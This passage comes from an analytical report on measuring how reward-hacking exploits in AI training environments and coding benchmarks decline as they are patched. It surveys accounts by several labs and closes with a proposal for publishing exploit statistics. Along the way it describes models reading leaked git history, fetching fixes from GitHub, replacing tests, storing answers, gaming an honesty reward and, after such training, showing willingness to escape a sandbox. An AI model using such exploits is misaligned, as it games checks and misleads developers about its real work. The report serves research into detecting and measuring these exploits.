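Paired designs need fewer attempts. Zeng and colleagues tested every revision on the same 102 tasks, so differences between tasks largely cancel out in comparisons between revisions. Given the clustering estimated earlier, this design needs about 7,000 attempts per revision (68 per task) instead of 17,300, provided the conclusion is limited to those tasks.

Scoring the same submissions against both revisions, as Zhong and colleagues did on KernelBench, can reduce the required sample size much further, because only submissions whose result changes are informative. If the newer revision blocks an extra 1 per cent of submissions and lets no new ones through, about 800 submissions are enough. If it blocks an extra 2 per cent and lets through 1 per cent that previously failed, the net change is the same but about 2,400 are needed. This method works only for attackers that cannot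 see the verifier.

Splitting the data into many comparisons makes each comparison less statistically powerful. Zhong and colleagues tested eight published exploits on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with roughly one attempt per exploit on each task. Every exploit's success rate fell after patching, by 2 to 15 percentage points, but no single drop was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The combined drop, from 50 to 39 per cent, was clearly significant.

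### Small residues in training

Distinguishing an exploit rate of 0.1 per cent from zero matters because reinforcement learning can make rare exploits very common. In one open experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B trained on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate fault that let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of runs. It discovered the exploit after 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in about 79 per cent of evaluation runs. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the tests. The same model trained without the fault hacked in about 0 per cent of runs.

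A test before training could easily have missed the problem. At a rate of 0.09 per cent, 306 attempts have a 76 per cent chance of including no hacks, and it takes about 3,300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The training run made at least 256 attempts per step, so it passed 3,300 within 13 steps.

A model can also learn to cheat from the examples it trains on before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and a test file that the models could alter. Because a program can check the arithmetic exactly, the researchers could count hacks without relying on a judge. They first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the tests, about 1.2 per cent of them by cheating. Both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero and finished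 above 96 per cent.

Other models responded very differently to the same examples. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. When Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning without the examples, only two of eight models learned to hack, although the exploit was available to all eight.

The share of cheating examples also affected hacking. Khalifa and colleagues trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheats. Hacking started later with 5 per cent than with the higher shares. In Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate also levelled off lower, at about 19 per cent compared with roughly 50 per cent for the higher shares. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the smaller share only delayed hacking, which eventually reached about 80 per cent with all three shares.

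The hacking rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards, even when the sample is large enough to measure it well. A developer comparing two revisions for use in training could instead train copies of the same model on each revision for the same number of steps, then measure how often each copy hacks. The developer would need several copies per revision, because when a model first discovers a rare exploit depends partly on luck.

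## What laboratories and benchmark maintainers publish about their fixes

AI developers are in the best position to find out whether exploit rates converge as environments are patched, because they patch many environments while training models in them and have, or could keep, the old models, revisions and logs. Several developers described this work in 2026. Their accounts describe in detail how exploits appear and return, but they include only one series of exploit rates across revisions, and that series is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

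### A search that ended at zero

*MiMo-V2.6* charts the share of environments that Xiaomi's attacking agent could exploit over successive rounds of cleanup. The team gave the agent examples of exploits from early experiments, such as recovering a solution from cached files. The agent also found many exploits that the team had not seen during training. The team continued until the agent found no exploit in any environment, so the curve has to end at zero.

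That zero is stronger evidence the harder the agent searched, but the team's description of the search omits the agent's underlying model and the number of attempts it made. Three failures in an environment, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 per cent.

Xiaomi also released some of its environments, so outsiders have been able to look for exploits in them. General Reasoning, a company that used them to train its own model, was one that did. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, report that in 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks (19 per cent), the code that the model was supposed to write was still on the main branch of the project's repository. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, cites a post by Vals.ai whose title puts the share of leaking tasks at two-thirds.

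It isn't certain that Xiaomi's agent missed hundreds of leaks. The Xiaomi team says it removed all later history from every task, which should have removed leaks of this kind. But it may have packaged the public tasks separately, or released a revision from before the cleanup. A revision number on the chart and on the released tasks would have shown whether the agent missed these leaks or never searched the versions that contain them.

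The team also measured hacking during its final training run, where confirmed hacking stayed below 2 per cent of attempts. Each training step included 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 in total, so a rate just under 2 per cent would still mean nearly 500 hacks per step.

The true share could be higher, because the grading model confirmed a hack only if there was evidence that the solution depended on a leaked or external answer, which may leave out other exploits, such as tampering with tests. The training software also discarded tasks on which all 16 attempts passed, so a task could have dropped out before the grading model examined it if every attempt used the same exploit.

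A low share of hacks also does not show that the cleanup worked. Confirmed hacks earned no reward, the model was instructed not to retrieve existing solutions, and earlier training had included examples of MiMo correcting its own attempts to cheat. Any of these could have kept hacking rare in environments that were still exploitable.

### What 305 fixes add up to

General Reasoning's record is the most detailed account of patching during a training run. The company trained a model to work in teams, with one copy leading up to eight others. During the run, its developers merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories of environment code. They audited the training logs every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Software searched the logs for suspicious signs, such as attempts to read the grader's files or many sessions with exactly the same score. The developers also reconstructed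 what the model had built in the three best sessions from each environment.

Many of the 305 fixes dealt with crashes, wrong reference answers or teams of models interfering with each other's files, so the total is not a count of exploits. Zarov and colleagues list six categories in which the model was rewarded for work it had not properly done.

| Problem | Repositories with at least one fix |
|---|---|
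| Reference answers or hidden test names in feedback and error messages | 60 |
| High scores for constant or trivial answers | 16 |
| Existing software doing work that the model should have done itself | 15 |
| Solutions that the model could recover from the workspace or the internet | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards, such as a reward for each tool call | 11 |
| Stored answers to public test cases | 2 |

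A repository can appear in several categories. The counts for all categories, including those unrelated to exploits, add up to 334, and the six categories in the table account for 118 of that total, or about a third. Another 23 repositories needed fixes in a category that includes honest work blocked by the new protections. This suggests that over-strict patches were common, although Zarov and colleagues do not report how much honest work the patched environments rejected.

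The company ran an audit every few days, so it must have had enough data for a long series of hacking rates. Its appendix on reward hacking gives only totals for the whole run, so readers cannot tell whether the last hundred fixes took as long to accumulate as the first hundred. Even if the appendix had dated the fixes, the dates would be hard to interpret without the number of sessions in each audit, because a larger audit would tend to find more problems.

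The appendix does include some measurements from individual environments. In OpenSWE, a collection of software-repair tasks, models had been finding the correct fix in the repository's later history. After the developers removed that history, an audit found that 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The 24 sessions therefore earned about 87 per cent of the total reward, so the exploit probably influenced training much more than its frequency of 36 per cent suggests.

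This is good evidence of displacement, but it doesn't include an exploit rate from before the patch. A fall to 24 would be considerable progress if 60 of 66 sessions had previously used the repository's history. If only 24 had, the patch might just have moved the same sessions to another exploit.

Another case does include a comparison between revisions. Models had to write a C compiler, which the environment ran on test programs they could see. To catch stored answers, the grader also used copies with different variable names and spacing. One team of models stored the correct outputs in a table that ignored those differences. The table worked on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best honest compiler scored 289. When the developers altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of them.

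That result shows only that the new revision blocks this particular table; a better table might still work. Zarov and colleagues regard new test programs for every build as the complete fix, because a model can't store answers to programs that don't exist yet. More generally, they conclude that developers should enforce the property they want instead of blocking each way around it.

In one environment, a developer could measure an exploit without a judge. The task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that reported an error for every input scored exactly 28.74, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on that score, which suggests an exploit rate of about 24 per cent. The developers could repeat this count after each patch with almost no effort. The count would miss a model that slightly improved on the trivial answer, so it would work best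 alongside an inspection of the highest-scoring sessions.

### New environments arriving faster than repairs

A collection of environments can become more exploitable even if every patch works. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its review system could check them. A person had to assess every environment that the system flagged, and exploitable or misconfigured environments began to appear faster than the company could remove or repair them.

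Suppose a developer adds *A* environments a month, a share *q* of them are exploitable, and reviewers repair a share *d* of the exploitable ones each month. If these values stay constant, the number of exploitable environments settles at

*H* = *qA* / *d*.

If a developer adds 1,000 environments a month, a tenth of them exploitable, and repairs a quarter of the exploitable ones each month, the number of exploitable environments settles at 400. Doubling production to 2,000 raises that number to 800, even with the same repair rate. A floor in the exploit rate of a whole training collection could therefore come from the pace of production rather than from hard-to-repair faults. A developer could check this by tracking a fixed batch of environments separately from the new ones.

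In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only after repairing them. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as exploits, so the share that models could exploit may have been much smaller. It could also have been larger, since some flaws escaped detection. Anthropic adds that reviewers sometimes mistook real warnings for false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

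Repeating the review a few months later would have shown whether the share had fallen. The company required every repaired environment to pass a new certification, but the requirement doesn't show how often models found another exploit in a certified environment.

In an earlier case, in February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this behaviour. It therefore trained the same checkpoint on both the original and the changed environments. Comparing how often the behaviour appeared after equal amounts of training on each would have come close to isolating the effect of the changes, but Anthropic does not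 report that comparison.

The company evidently has some of the material for testing new models in old environments. To study the effects of reward hacking, it trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model was then willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems; it had misbehaved less before this training. The same set of environments, kept fixed, could also serve as a standard test for each new generation of models.

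Rogero reports that in July 2026, new misuse of an internal OpenAI system followed a patch within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since identified their training environments as a source of their recent problems, according to Fortune (2026). In a later post on its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. Anthropic has direct experience of the problem, so its statement is some evidence against the view that exploits simply run out. However, it gives no figures for this claim, and the added difficulty could come from the growing number of environments as well as from stronger models.

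### The same leak in many benchmarks

The best-known leak in public environments concerns SWE-bench. Each task gives the model a copy of a project from before a known bug was fixed, and the model has to fix the bug. If the copy also contains the project's later history, the model can look up the real fix. Users reported in 2025 that models did this. According to Gui, later reports described the same exploit on SWE-bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Zarov and colleagues also found it in two collections of training environments. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, lists it first among the exploits the company encountered on SWE-bench Pro.

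Removing the later history blocks this leak in one benchmark, and that repair should last. But people keep building environments from repositories, and some repeat the mistake. So the exploit can disappear from repaired environments while remaining common across the field. Shared software for preparing repositories would help more than separate repairs. General Reasoning now rebuilds every repository so that nothing later than the task's starting point is reachable.

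According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team closed this leak before training, but in later stages of training, models found many new ways to get the fix, mostly by connecting to GitHub. The team kept network access because models need it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, it blocked commands that combined a repository link with a network-access tool, and told the model why. After inspecting training runs by hand, the team concluded that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated".

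That conclusion would be more informative if the number of runs inspected were reported. The block also works by recognising particular combinations of text, so it is closer to a list of forbidden methods than to a rule about where the solution may come from. Rogero cites a later paper by members of the Qwen team, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), for the more cautious finding that monitoring and penalising particular patterns reduces hacking but does not eliminate it.

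General Reasoning used broader network rules that specified which sites, pages and types of request each task could use. It enforced them outside the container, where the model couldn't change them. Its developers still had to adapt the rules to individual tasks, because a package registry that the model needs for ordinary work may also offer a newer version of the project the model is supposed to repair.

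### Attempts that can no longer succeed

Models may keep looking for a leak after developers have closed it. Gui tested this with 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. The tasks came from a private collection, the repositories contained no later history, and the models had no network access. Eight models from several developers, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, attempted each task three times. They could read files but not change them, and had to propose a solution.

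Nearly every model searched for the answer at least once. Some looked for later versions of the code in the project's history, some searched the version-control system's internal storage, and some searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy or hidden tests. The searches were most common on the hardest tasks. The two tasks where no model searched were correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, both trivial.

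These exploits could not succeed, by design, but the models still attempted them. A developer who recorded only successful exploits would correctly conclude that the patches had worked in this environment, but would miss that the models would probably use the same exploit again in another environment with the leak. Recording attempts as well would separate the effect of a patch from a change in the model's inclination to cheat.

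Gui counts attempted reward hacking fairly broadly. The study classes searching system directories as the most severe kind, but a programmer might do the same to check which libraries are available. Gui acknowledges this problem for one task, which involves a faulty build system and requires looking at installed packages. The results also show which kinds of search each model used on each task, but not how many of its three runs included one, so they do not provide a hacking rate.

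Gui believes the models learned to search for leaked answers in training environments where this had worked. This is plausible, and it would mean that leaks in an environment have effects long after a developer fixes them. But the study did not compare models trained with and without such leaks. Models could also have picked up some of these habits from the work of human programmers, who often consult a project's history.

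Claude Opus 4.8 did almost none of this, and Gui concludes that earlier reports of reward hacking by Claude models no longer apply to recent ones. That conclusion is too strong, because Cursor found that the same model had retrieved a known solution in most of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor's auditing model wasn't told which runs had passed, so the result is harder to dismiss as a bias against successful runs. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and software, and the models in Cursor's study had access to answers that those in Gui's did not. The studies show how much one model's behaviour depends on the environment, and neither establishes that the model has stopped cheating.

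### What the accounts leave out

The table compares the four accounts that describe their procedures in most detail. "No" means the account of the fixes or tests does not provide the item.

| Source | Revision identified | Attacker named | Search effort | Runs | Distinct exploits | Legitimate solve rate | Same model retested | Environment released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6* | By cleanup round | No | No | No | Examples only | No | Attacking agent rerun | In part |
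| Zarov and colleagues | No | Yes, the model in training | Time limit, which rose during training | 10,000–100,000 sessions per audit | No, fixes by category | No | No | Some were already public |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gui | One hardened version | Yes, nine models | No | 540 | 15 patterns of attempt | No | No | Logs of attempts only |

None of the four accounts includes a legitimate solve rate for successive revisions. The Xiaomi team came closest by checking that reference solutions passed in eight repeated runs, but that is not evidence that other honest solutions pass. Three of the accounts also include no retest of the same attacker on a later revision.

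The Terminal-Bench experiment by Zeng and colleagues supplies most of these items, so the gaps are not inherent in this kind of work. However, it covers a selected set of benchmark tasks, not environments that a developer was using to train a new model.

### Why the public record is thin

Commercial interest is probably one reason companies don't publish exploit rates. A good environment takes effort to build, competitors could train their own models in it, and a high exploit rate would embarrass the company that published it. But this better explains why companies keep environments private than why they don't publish rates. A competitor learns very little from being told that an unnamed attacker's success rate fell from 20 to 11 per cent. Moreover, General Reasoning published a detailed description of its own mistakes, and Xiaomi released environments that outsiders then found to be leaking.

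Publishing exploits can also help models use them, as the hinted attacks on unpatched Terminal-Bench tasks showed. Those hints no longer helped after hardening, so publishing an exploit after patching it probably adds little risk in that environment. The risk is greater elsewhere, because the history leak keeps reappearing in new collections and future models may learn about it from their training data. These are good reasons to withhold exploit methods but not counts.

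Another obstacle to measurement is that developers patch environments during training to stop the current model from learning the wrong thing, and they can continue without knowing exactly why hacking became rarer. Measuring a patch's effect would require keeping a copy of the old environment and an old model, then using computing time on a comparison that doesn't improve the new model. Other conditions also change during training. General Reasoning, for example, increased the time limit for its sessions, which gave its models more opportunity to search for exploits as well as to do the work.

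Public benchmarks are hard to follow across revisions because users often abandon them, and corrected versions sometimes get new names or stay private. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, citing contamination, meaning that answers had entered the models' training data. Other researchers have released a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench Pro as SWE-Bench Pro Verified. The Xiaomi team privately corrected faulty environments in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, before testing its models on it. These decisions make sense for someone who wants a reliable score now, but they leave few benchmarks on which the same models have attempted several revisions.

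Maintainers also repair faults that are not exploits. The Xiaomi team's audit distinguishes wrong solutions that pass, which may indicate an exploit, from correct solutions that fail, which indicate tests that are too strict. Repairing an over-strict test should raise the legitimate solve rate without affecting exploits, while blocking an exploit lowers the overall pass rate. If a maintainer makes both repairs in one revision and publishes only the new pass rate, the two effects can cancel out. Contamination is a separate problem, because a model that remembers the answer can pass even in an environment with no faults.

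### The smallest useful record

A developer could release enough data for a basic test without describing any exploits. The table below shows such a record, with invented figures. For each revision that has a figure, an older and a newer model each attempt the same 1,200 tasks twice, once as attackers and once with ordinary instructions. The budget and the judging rules stay the same throughout. The developer did not use either model to find exploits when patching the environments.

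| Out of 1,200 attempts | Revision 0 | Revision 1 | Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, older model | 240 | 132 | 31 |
| Successful attacks, newer model | 480 | – | 96 |
| Honest solutions accepted, older model | 900 | 896 | 890 |
| Honest solutions accepted, newer model | 1,020 | – | 1,010 |

A developer who tested only the model current at the time would see the attack success rate fall from 20 per cent (240 attacks) to 8 per cent (96). The other figures show that the newer model was twice as successful on the original environments, and that the patches cut its success rate by four-fifths while barely affecting honest work. Establishing all of this requires results from both models.

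Revision 1, the first patch, multiplied the older model's success rate by 0.55. If every patch had done the same, the rate at revision 5 would be 20 × 0.55⁵, or about 1 per cent, which is 12 successful attacks instead of the actual 31. The difference is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, so progress has probably slowed. The success rate could be levelling off above zero or still falling towards zero more slowly, and only later revisions would show which.

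Waiting until revision 5 greatly reduces the number of attempts the test needs. If the older model's rate were approaching a floor of 2 per cent, it would be 6.5 per cent at revision 2, compared with a forecast of 6.05 per cent. Distinguishing the two rates would take more than 40,000 attempts on each side of the comparison.

The task list has to stay the same, even if the developer later removes some tasks from training. Deleting half of the 240 tasks that the older model exploited would reduce its success rate from 20 to about 11 per cent without making any remaining task harder to exploit. That is almost exactly the effect of the first patch in the table. Developers remove tasks, sometimes for good reasons, so they should report the number removed separately and keep testing the original tasks.

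To interpret the record, outsiders also need to know whether the attacker could read the verifier, how many attempts or tokens it had, and how often the judge was wrong on a sample that people had checked. If the models' names were sensitive, the developer could call them A and B, as long as each letter always meant the same model. For each revision, it could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. If the developer later released an environment, anyone could use the hash to check which revision it was. That would have settled the uncertainty about Xiaomi's leaking tasks.

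To show whether new exploits were running out, the developer could also report how many kinds of exploit appeared once, twice or more often in each revision. These counts are enough to make the estimates of undiscovered exploits described earlier, without revealing how the exploits work. The developer would need to keep its definitions of the kinds, even if it didn't publish them, to classify later exploits the same way.

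The whole record in the table requires 12,000 attempts. Xiaomi's model made about twice as many in a single step of its training.
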